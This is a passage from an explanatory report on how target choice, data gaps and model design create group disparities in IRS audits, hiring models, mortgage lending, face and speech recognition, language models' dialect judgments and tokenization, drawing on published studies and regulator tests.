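| How returns are ranked for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
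|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Total underreported tax, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Overclaimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Selecting audits by predicted total underreported tax would have reversed the gap in audit rates, while selecting them by predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the IRS's results. The details of the IRS's selection process are confidential, but public documents describe its main EITC audit programme as a way to find people who are ineligible for credits. The evidence that the choice of target contributed to the gap is therefore strong, although the researchers had to rely on their own approximation of the IRS's models.

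The two targets pick out different mistakes. Credits have a maximum ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014), but hidden income can be any size. The largest underpayments came mainly from people who had reported so little of their business income that they appeared to qualify for the EITC, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The largest overclaims of credits usually involved a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The random audits found wrongly claimed dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Family law and tax rules probably contribute to this difference. Someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

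The gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants came from the kind of error the IRS was looking for. Elzayn and colleagues ranked returns by the chance of finding an error of at least $100 and compared the results with a ranking by expected dollars. When the target was total underreported tax, ranking by the chance of an error raised the Black audit rate relative to that of other claimants. But the IRS was looking for overclaimed credits, and with that target the same change lowered the relative rate. Trying to catch as many errors as possible, instead of recovering the most money, therefore doesn't explain the gap.

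Faulty predictions probably widened the gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap between Black and other claimants would have been about 1.1 percentage points, but the predictive model produced a gap of 1.75. Missing data is one likely reason. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black taxpayers' returns, compared with 37% for other taxpayers. An eligible Black father is therefore more likely to look ineligible. When the team removed six inputs strongly associated with race from their own model, the gap shrank substantially and the model detected almost as much overclaiming.

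Changing the model's target to total underreported tax would make EITC audits nearly ten times as expensive, because most of the returns selected would have substantial business income. Auditing one of those returns costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed number of experienced auditors, the IRS would probably have to conduct fewer audits.

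The IRS (2023) wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own research had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially cut audits by mail of certain credits, and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also blamed dishonest tax preparers, who file a disproportionate share of returns for low-income and minority taxpayers.

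High-risk preparers can explain only a small part of the gap. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), Black taxpayers were 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used these preparers. Even if the IRS had audited only these preparers' clients, at random, it would have audited Black claimants at about 1.4 times the rate of others, rather than the actual three times. The subcommittee could not yet tell whether the IRS's reforms were working.

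Conditions since then have not favoured costlier audits. CBS News reported in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* that the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, which gives the IRS a reason to keep auditing credit claims. Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale. These figures are about money, so they don't show whether the racial gap has changed.

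### Hiring models trained on current employees

The hiring vendor pymetrics scored job applicants on how they played online games, which measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. The games did not refer to race or sex, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. A model recommended any applicant who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone else, since an average position drew about 2,400 applications.

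To build a model, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 of an employer's current staff in the role. It then trained the model to tell those employees apart from random people in its database. The model therefore measured how closely applicants resembled current employees, rather than how well they would do the job. The training data did not include people who had taken the job and failed, or people who would have done well but were never hired.

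This target can reproduce imbalances from past hiring. Suppose 45 of an employer's 50 staff come from group A, and pymetrics' database is half A and half B. Suppose also that 70% of A and 30% of B share a style of play that has nothing to do with the job. That style will appear in 66% of the staff but only 50% of the database, so the model will score applicants higher for it, and a larger share of applicants from A will benefit. Using only the best performers as examples would not solve the problem, because the employer can choose only among people it hired.

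Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this happened at pymetrics. They had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the scores predicted performance, and they could not see how the company developed its models. Earlier, outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and found that the training process did constrain them to avoid adverse impact, the US regulators' term for a large and statistically significant shortfall in a group's selection rate. A model can pass such a check on one sample of people and still fail it among actual applicants, but the records do not show whether that was the reason here.

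### Why the pooled figures looked acceptable

The models easily satisfied the four-fifths rule across all positions combined, but the results differed when the researchers tested each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination call for.

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio, pooled | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
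| Positions with enough applicants to test | 877 | 748 | 883 | 772 |
| Tested positions with adverse impact | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

A position counted as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. Among hundreds of positions, some will meet that standard by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. They tested 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants and found it in 82 (10.6%). Without the correction, the figure would have been 17.6%. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, perhaps partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply.

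Pooling hides gaps by averaging them with results from other jobs. Suppose a model for a warehouse job recommends 70% of both groups, and a model for an analyst job recommends 60% of White and 42% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for the analyst job is 0.70. If each group sends half its applications to each job, the pooled rates are 65% and 56%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. If Black applicants instead send three-quarters of their applications to the warehouse job, their pooled rate is 63% and the ratio rises to 0.97, even though the analyst model hasn't changed. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, for example if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

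Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier pooled the data and found nothing that called for scrutiny. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms also appears to let vendors merge data from different positions and employers.

Testing by position exaggerates some gaps between groups. Each group's rate is compared with the highest group rate at that position, which is often high partly by luck when several groups are small. The correction for multiple tests does not fix this. Missing data are a bigger problem, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants from a group had stated their race, which excluded more than half of the positions for Black applicants. They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact. That is reasonable for the number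 of people affected, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low if the untested positions differ from the tested ones.

### The same people rejected repeatedly

Most applicants applied to only one position, but more than 500,000 applied to several. Of those who applied to four, 10% received only rejections from the models, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, those shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

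Some of this follows from how pymetrics worked. It reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model got the same score at both. Different models could also weigh the same results in similar ways.

To find out whether these applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of them through its other models, which gave results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. But people apply to only a few jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to jobs like the ones each person had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

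Someone who would do poorly in many jobs should expect many rejections, even from unrelated employers, so repeated rejection does not prove that the shared vendor made mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the résumé experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters showed no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. But its fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, which removes the differences in quality that would lead real employers to reject the same people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor. The evidence that pymetrics' decisions were correlated is stronger than the evidence that people were turned down for jobs they would have done well.

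### Who gets to examine a system

Each of these teams needed an organisation willing to open its records. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital and contacted the manufacturer only after completing their analysis. The tax study had co-authors at the IRS and the Treasury, and IRS policy limited what they could publish about how the agency selects returns. Bommasani and colleagues had a contract that stopped pymetrics from vetoing their findings, but their access ended in December 2025. Organisations that open their records may differ from those that refuse, so these three studies cannot show how common badly chosen targets are.

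Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data or recording applicants' race. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as the EU requires of very large online platforms.

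## Lending records: unequal information about borrowers

US mortgage lenders must disclose much of what hiring vendors can keep private. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, they report nearly every application to the government, including the applicant's race and sex and the lender's decision. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) matched these reports to records from companies that collect mortgage payments. The data covered about 212 million applications from 2004 to 2023, with repayment records for 39 million of the resulting loans. They counted a borrower as defaulting if a payment was 90 days late in the first two years.

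| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median credit score of applicants (2018 onwards) | 761 | 678 | 707 | 739 |
| Median income of applicants | $104,000 | $58,000 | $64,000 | $74,000 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 1.8% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 2.3% |

Lenders also turned down Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White and Asian ones. The team applied six definitions of fairness to these records and reached markedly different conclusions with different definitions.

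Records like these can show whom lenders approved, what they charged and who defaulted. But the default figures cover only people who got a mortgage. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so judging whether a rejection was a mistake requires an estimate.

### Why a short credit history is harder to score

A credit score turns someone's borrowing record into an estimate of their risk of default. The main ingredients are the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much of the available credit the person is using, and the mix of loan types. A model fitted to past borrowers combines these into a probability of default, $\delta$, and the score is

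$$\text{Score} = a + b\,\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the scale. If 600 stands for odds of 10 to 1 that a borrower will repay, and every 40 points doubles the odds, then 680 stands for 40 to 1, or a 2.4% risk of default. US law keeps race out of the formula, and scoring companies leave out income too.

The same formula works less well on a short history. Suppose careful borrowers miss 2% of their monthly payments and risky borrowers miss 10%. After 12 payments on one credit card, 22% of the careful borrowers have missed at least one, while 28% of the risky ones have missed none. After 300 payments on several accounts, nearly every careful borrower has missed between 2 and 11 payments, and a typical risky borrower has missed about 30. Telling the two groups apart takes longer with real files, because someone who loses a job may miss several payments in a row.

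A single late payment also counts for more in a short file, where it might be one payment in 12 instead of one in 300. According to an article republished by Giving Compass, one or two old late payments can disproportionately lower the score of someone with a thin file, and having a thin file itself lowers the score. A smaller share of a group with thinner files can then pass a high cut-off, even if the group is equally creditworthy, as the theory of thin records predicts.

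### How much less the scores reveal

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this difference using anonymised credit reports for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They linked the reports to property deeds and marketing data, and used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default in the two years after a mortgage application.

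To include rejected applicants, the researchers looked at their other debts. More than 90% of applicants had another loan, so they could see whether someone refused a mortgage later fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. Among people who did get mortgages, this measure was closely related to mortgage default. It can't capture the extra strain a mortgage would have put on someone who never had one.

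The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

The scores were also not calibrated across groups, meaning that borrowers with the same score had different default rates depending on their group. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that noise alone can produce this pattern if the groups' underlying risks differ, so it does not necessarily mean that the scores systematically overstate or understate one group's risk.

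### The model or the file

Blattner and Nelson tested whether fitting a formula mostly to white, better-off borrowers explains the accuracy gap. They built their own models from the records of about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Fitting a separate model for each group made no meaningful difference to the gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. This was true whether they used a simple model or machine learning.

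The contents of the files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Past defaults also made prediction harder. The AUC was 0.82 for people with no default on file and 0.72 for people with a serious one, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have a serious default.

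To work out how much of the gap came from differences in credit files, the researchers sorted applicants into nine types by the thickness of the file, whether it included a mortgage, and the severity of any past default. AUC was 0.054 lower for minority applicants overall, and 0.025 of that gap (46%) arose because they more often had the types of file that predict poorly. The team's highest estimate was 53%. These figures include the effects of past defaults and of never having had a mortgage, although they are sometimes read as the effect of thin files alone.

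The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no default on file, meaning the scores were worse at predicting a first default by a minority or low-income borrower. Blattner and Nelson found some support for the explanation that these borrowers' incomes are less stable. A perfect payment history gives little warning that someone is about to lose a job. Adding payday-loan records to the models did not shrink the gap, which counts against another possible explanation, that these borrowers more often use payday lenders, which may not report missed payments to the main credit bureaus.

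### What the noise costs in approvals

A less accurate score matters only if it changes lenders' decisions. To estimate how often it does, Blattner and Nelson needed to know the risk of borrowers who only just get approved. They used the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in their local communities. Banks tend to lend more just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, borrowers who only just get approved have a 30% risk of default.

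The estimates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, close enough that the researchers found no sign of a stricter standard for minority applicants. Average default rates could not have shown whether the standard was stricter because of infra-marginality, which also makes the success rates of police searches misleading.

The researchers then built a model of a lender that sees a noisy credit score and some other information. About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50% of other applicants. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving creditworthy people whom lenders had rejected by mistake.

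For low-income applicants, the same improvement would raise approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify loans that lenders should not have made. The claim that noise accounts for half of the approval gap therefore applies to minority applicants, not disadvantaged borrowers in general. It also depends on the model's assumptions, including that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are. The researchers counted applicants as rejected if they had no new mortgage within nine months, which would include people who decided not to buy.

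Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined how much of the approval gap remains among applicants who look equally risky. Many lenders use automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether to approve a loan without using race. These systems recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. Such factors explained most of the difference in lenders' denial rates, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. At least part of that remaining gap was due to information the researchers couldn't see directly. A 2024 version of the paper concluded that differential treatment has recently mattered less than earlier research suggested.

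This is good evidence against widespread disparate treatment in approvals and is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's findings. Adjusting for credit scores also hides the effect of any noise in them, just as adjusting for criminal records hides the effect of unequal policing.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

Machine learning changes whom a lender considers risky, even if it doesn't close the accuracy gap. In a hypothetical pool of 300 borrowers, half are from group A and half from group B, and risk depends only on which of three levels of debt a borrower has. A traditional model that fits a straight line to the default rates gets the rate slightly wrong at all three levels.

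| Debt | Actual default rate | Straight-line prediction | Borrowers in A | Borrowers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1% | 40 | 60 |
| Medium | 3% | 5% | 70 | 30 |
| High | 10% | 9% | 40 | 60 |

A more flexible model would predict the actual rates. It would lower the predicted risk only for people with medium debt, who make up 47% of group A but 20% of group B. The average predicted risk would go from 5% in both groups to 4.6% in A and 5.4% in B. The new model creates this gap even though it is more accurate and has not inferred anyone's group.

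Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of change in the US mortgage market in *Predictably Unequal?*. They described the results of an early draft on VoxEU. Using about 10 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, they compared a logit model, a standard statistical method, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Neither model used race. The random forest gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower predicted risk than the logit model did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

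The random forest might have done this by inferring race from combinations of income, credit score and loan size. To separate the effect of inferring race from the effect of flexibility, the team first added race to the logit model, then replaced the logit with a random forest that also included race. If the benefit of machine learning came mainly from inferring race, adding race to the logit should have captured most of it. That step accounted for less than 10% of the total improvement in accuracy in the early draft, and up to about 30% in a 2020 draft, which still leaves most of the improvement to flexibility. This fits with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group added little.

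Even a small gain in accuracy can change the predictions for one group, so the split does not show who gains and who loses. But the published article also attributes the growth in interest rate differences mainly to flexibility.

When Fuster and colleagues simulated a market in which lenders adopted the new model, the differences in interest rates widened, but more Black and Hispanic applicants got a mortgage. One plausible reason for the increase in approvals is that a more accurate model identifies some safe borrowers whom the old model would have rejected. The approval result is less certain than the interest rate result because the data contained only mortgages that lenders had already granted.

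### Price gaps at online and traditional lenders

A lender that charges one group higher interest rates may be covering a higher risk of default, or may be charging as much as those borrowers will pay. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found a way to distinguish these explanations in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many US mortgages against default. They charge lenders a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Default risk therefore costs the lender the same for two borrowers who are in the same band on both measures. If one pays 4.1% interest and the other 4.0%, default risk does not explain the difference.

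Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The same was true of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), another government programme. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that this cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year. They based their test on US fair-lending law as it stood before the rules changed in 2026. Under that law, a lender could justify a disparity by creditworthiness but not by pricing power.

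Online lenders had price gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. So removing the loan officer is not enough to remove a price gap. A pricing formula that ignores group membership could still produce one by charging more in areas with few competing lenders, or to people who seem unlikely to shop around.

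The test is convincing about default risk but doesn't rule out every other cost. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, so a higher rate may reflect a smaller fee rather than a higher overall price. The guarantee also doesn't protect investors from borrowers who refinance early, which affects the loan's value to them.

### Whether richer data narrows the gaps

Someone with a thin credit file may still have years of bank transactions, which show regular income, bills and how often the balance runs low. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) tests whether this cash-flow data helps predict repayment. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, built models using credit-bureau data, bank-account data or both. It planned to compare a traditional statistical method with XGBoost, a form of machine learning, on each set of data. The researchers checked the models' predictions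 against repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

According to FinRegLab, the machine-learning model that used both kinds of data predicted best overall and in every subgroup. It also approved the most people overall, and the most in most subgroups at most levels of acceptable risk. Machine learning with bureau data alone generally came second. Akoya's *The foundation beneath smarter credit* (2026) puts the increase in approvals at about 4% at mainstream cut-offs, but Akoya sells access to bank data, so it has an interest in promoting the result.

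Approval rates can rise for every group while the gap between groups grows. If approvals rise from 60% to 64% in one group and from 40% to 42% in another, the gap widens from 20 to 22 percentage points. Press coverage of the FinRegLab study described smaller differences in approval rates, which is encouraging, but the evidence for narrower gaps is weaker than the evidence for better predictions. The approvals were also simulated, and the repayment data came from people who had managed to open an account.

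Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that the kind of data matters. Payday-loan records did not reduce the accuracy gap. But when the researchers simulated lenders that used only credit scores, without the other information lenders normally have, wrongful rejections of minority and low-income applicants rose relative to those of other applicants.

Adding rent payments to credit files could give tenants the long payment record that a mortgage gives homeowners. Ten years of rent is 120 payments, compared with the 12 in the credit-card example. Including missed rent would lower some people's scores, so the effect on the gap would depend on who had missed payments and how often. Unlike most of what is in a credit file, a rent record doesn't require a lender's approval, although landlords often check credit scores too.

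## Controlled tests of face, speech and language systems

Lending records show what happened to real applicants, but nobody can rerun an old application with one detail changed. A researcher testing software can easily submit the same résumé under two names, and any consistent difference in the results is then caused by the name. Faces and voices are harder to vary one feature at a time, so researchers usually collect comparable samples from each group and count the errors. This shows whether the system works less well for one group's samples, but finding out why takes further tests.

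### How one threshold produces different false match rates

Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software wrongly declares a match. Suppose the scores for such pairs follow a bell curve in group A, and the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 25,000. If group B's curve has the same shape but sits half a standard deviation higher, B's rate is 1 in 3,500. If it sits two standard deviations higher, the rate is 1 in 39. Everyone faces the same threshold, but because it is so strict, a small shift between the groups has a large effect on their false match rates.

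According to *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such shifts can occur when the images used to train the software include too few people from a group. The software then learns less about how faces in that group differ, so it can mistake two strangers for the same person, which is called a false match. Underexposed photographs of people with dark skin have a different effect, making the software more likely to miss a true match. False match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent.

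*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to the issue. It tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female, not for matching them, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that about 80% or more of the people in two common test collections had lighter skin, so a developer could get a good overall score with software that often failed on darker-skinned women.

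NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 189 face-matching algorithms and 18 million photos. It found that false match rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces. This fits the explanation that the gaps come from training data, although NIST did not control what the developers trained on.

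The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that the rates can still be low in absolute terms. In one example from the 2019 study, the false match rate was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. Those rates matter little for unlocking a phone, but a search compares one face with many. If $f$ is the false match rate and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ people is

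$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a face search compares a photo separately with each of 1,000 people of the same group in a database, the chance of at least one false match is 10% for white men, 22% for Black men and 63% for Black women. Some search systems don't work this way, so NIST says they need their own tests.

More recent figures still show large gaps. The software company Verihubs cites a 2022 NIST report in which, at a single threshold, about 1 in 35 comparisons between different Nigerian women aged 65 and over gave a false match. Among Polish men between 35 and 50, only 1 in 25,000 did. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), also from a vendor, reports that the best-performing system in March 2025 made 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. These figures compare the extremes, so they overstate the gap most people would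 experience. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps had not disappeared by September 2026.

### The UK test of police face search

UK police compare faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, reports a test of the software they use. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody photos, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer's own photo was not in the database, so any match was false.

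| Threshold | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Each figure is the share of these searches that returned at least one false match. At 0.80, the rate among Black volunteers is 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, a difference that the overall average of 5.5% would hide.

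A threshold of 0.90 removes every false match, but it replaces the disparity in false matches with a disparity in missed ones. When the right photo was in the database, the software found it 99.0% of the time at 0.80. At 0.90, it found the photo 91.9% of the time overall and only 83.0% of the time for Black men.

A false match puts people whose photos are in the database at risk, and most false candidates come from the same group as the person in the search photo. Who gets falsely matched therefore depends on whom police search for as well as on the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the false top candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. It concluded that whom police search for can affect the results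 more than bias in the algorithm does. The algorithm's effect is still visible after reweighting, because Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the false top candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the candidates.

The police have not disclosed their threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police setting, the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the police had raised the threshold to reduce bias, then reversed the change after the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. The lost matches would have included both useful leads and wrong matches.

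The Home Office has bought replacement software. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group on the same photos, across a wide range of thresholds. This is strong evidence that face recognition can avoid large gaps between groups. It does not guarantee equal results in use, because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If 1% of Black women were prone to false matches, a random sample of 60 would have about a 55% chance of including none of those women.

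The real database is also about 100 times larger. In a test of a different system, described in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the false match rate rose from 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 5,700 when the list of wanted faces grew from 1,800 to 18,000.

Both laboratory tests used mostly clear photos and did not include human checking. Police inspectors examined photo quality and human checking in a November 2026 report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They found officers uploading blurred pictures, and investigators who didn't know that a match was only a lead. Even when officers check a match, they may miss an error. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after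 a face search. The force later told him that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology, although officers had assessed the images themselves.

Testing the software also can't show whom officers choose to scan, and replacing the algorithm would not change who is selected. In 2025, 24% of the people South Wales Police selected for face checks by smartphone were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of its population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

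### Speech recognition

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five systems did worse for Black speakers, with an average error rate of 35% compared with 19% for white speakers.

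At the time, such systems generally had an acoustic part, which links sounds to possible words, and a language part, which estimates which words are likely to occur together. Either part could have caused the gap. To test the acoustic part, the researchers found short phrases that both Black and white speakers had said word for word. The systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers, which differences in wording can't explain.

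The researchers then checked whether Black speakers' wording was harder to predict in general, and found no sign that it was. They had to use publicly available language models because the companies' own models were secret, so the evidence for an acoustic cause is stronger than the evidence against a linguistic one.

Later research supports both explanations, though pronunciation appears to matter more. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) linked errors in commercial systems mainly to differences in pronunciation, especially of vowels. But Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that systems made more errors around a grammatical feature of African American English, the habitual "be", as in "she be working" (she usually works). A 2025 review, *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English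 Speakers*, attributes such errors to standardised training data that often miss the dialect's changing sounds, vocabulary and style.

Newer systems make far fewer mistakes. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its Whisper system reported an error rate of 16.2% on the collection of African American speech from which Koenecke and colleagues had taken their Black speakers, compared with 35.6% for an earlier system, wav2vec 2.0. These figures do not measure the racial gap, because the test had no matched group of white speakers. Whisper has no separate acoustic and language parts, which makes it harder to locate the cause of an error. One approach is to examine each layer of the network, as *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) does for the dropping of final consonants, which can make "cold" sound like "coal".

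Differences in recording quality may also contribute to the racial gap in speech recognition accuracy. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that recording quality and dialect both varied from place to place in the African American collection, and that recording quality affected Whisper's accuracy. Koenecke and colleagues took their white speakers from a different collection, recorded in California, so even their comparison of identical phrases cannot rule out an effect of microphones and background noise.

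### Judging people by their dialect

Testing with text avoids the problem of recording quality. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short passages in African American English and in Standard American English, and asked about the writer of each one without mentioning race. Some of the passages were paired so that they had the same meaning in both dialects.

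The models associated the African American English passages with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched their writers to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a passage written by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When sentencing murderers to either life imprisonment or death, they chose death for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others. When the researchers asked the models directly about Black people, the more recent ones gave mostly positive descriptions, so a test that only named the group would have missed the problem.

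The experiment shows that dialect alone changed the models' answers. It does not show how often dialect affects real decisions, because courts do not decide cases on one passage and the models had to choose an answer. The newest model tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Later studies with different designs have found similar effects in other settings. Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, had native speakers of ten varieties of English rate replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the non-standard varieties. Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found negative associations and decisions about dialect speakers in every model they tested. But stating outright that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than writing in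 the dialect, so Hofmann's contrast between hidden and open prejudice does not hold for every group.

### Why the same text costs more in some languages

Companies often charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. A common way to create tokens starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program searches a large sample of text for the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until it has perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Common English words become single tokens early on, while words in a language that is rare in the sample stay in fragments. Hindi and Telugu words also start out in more pieces, because each letter takes up three bytes and an English letter takes up one.

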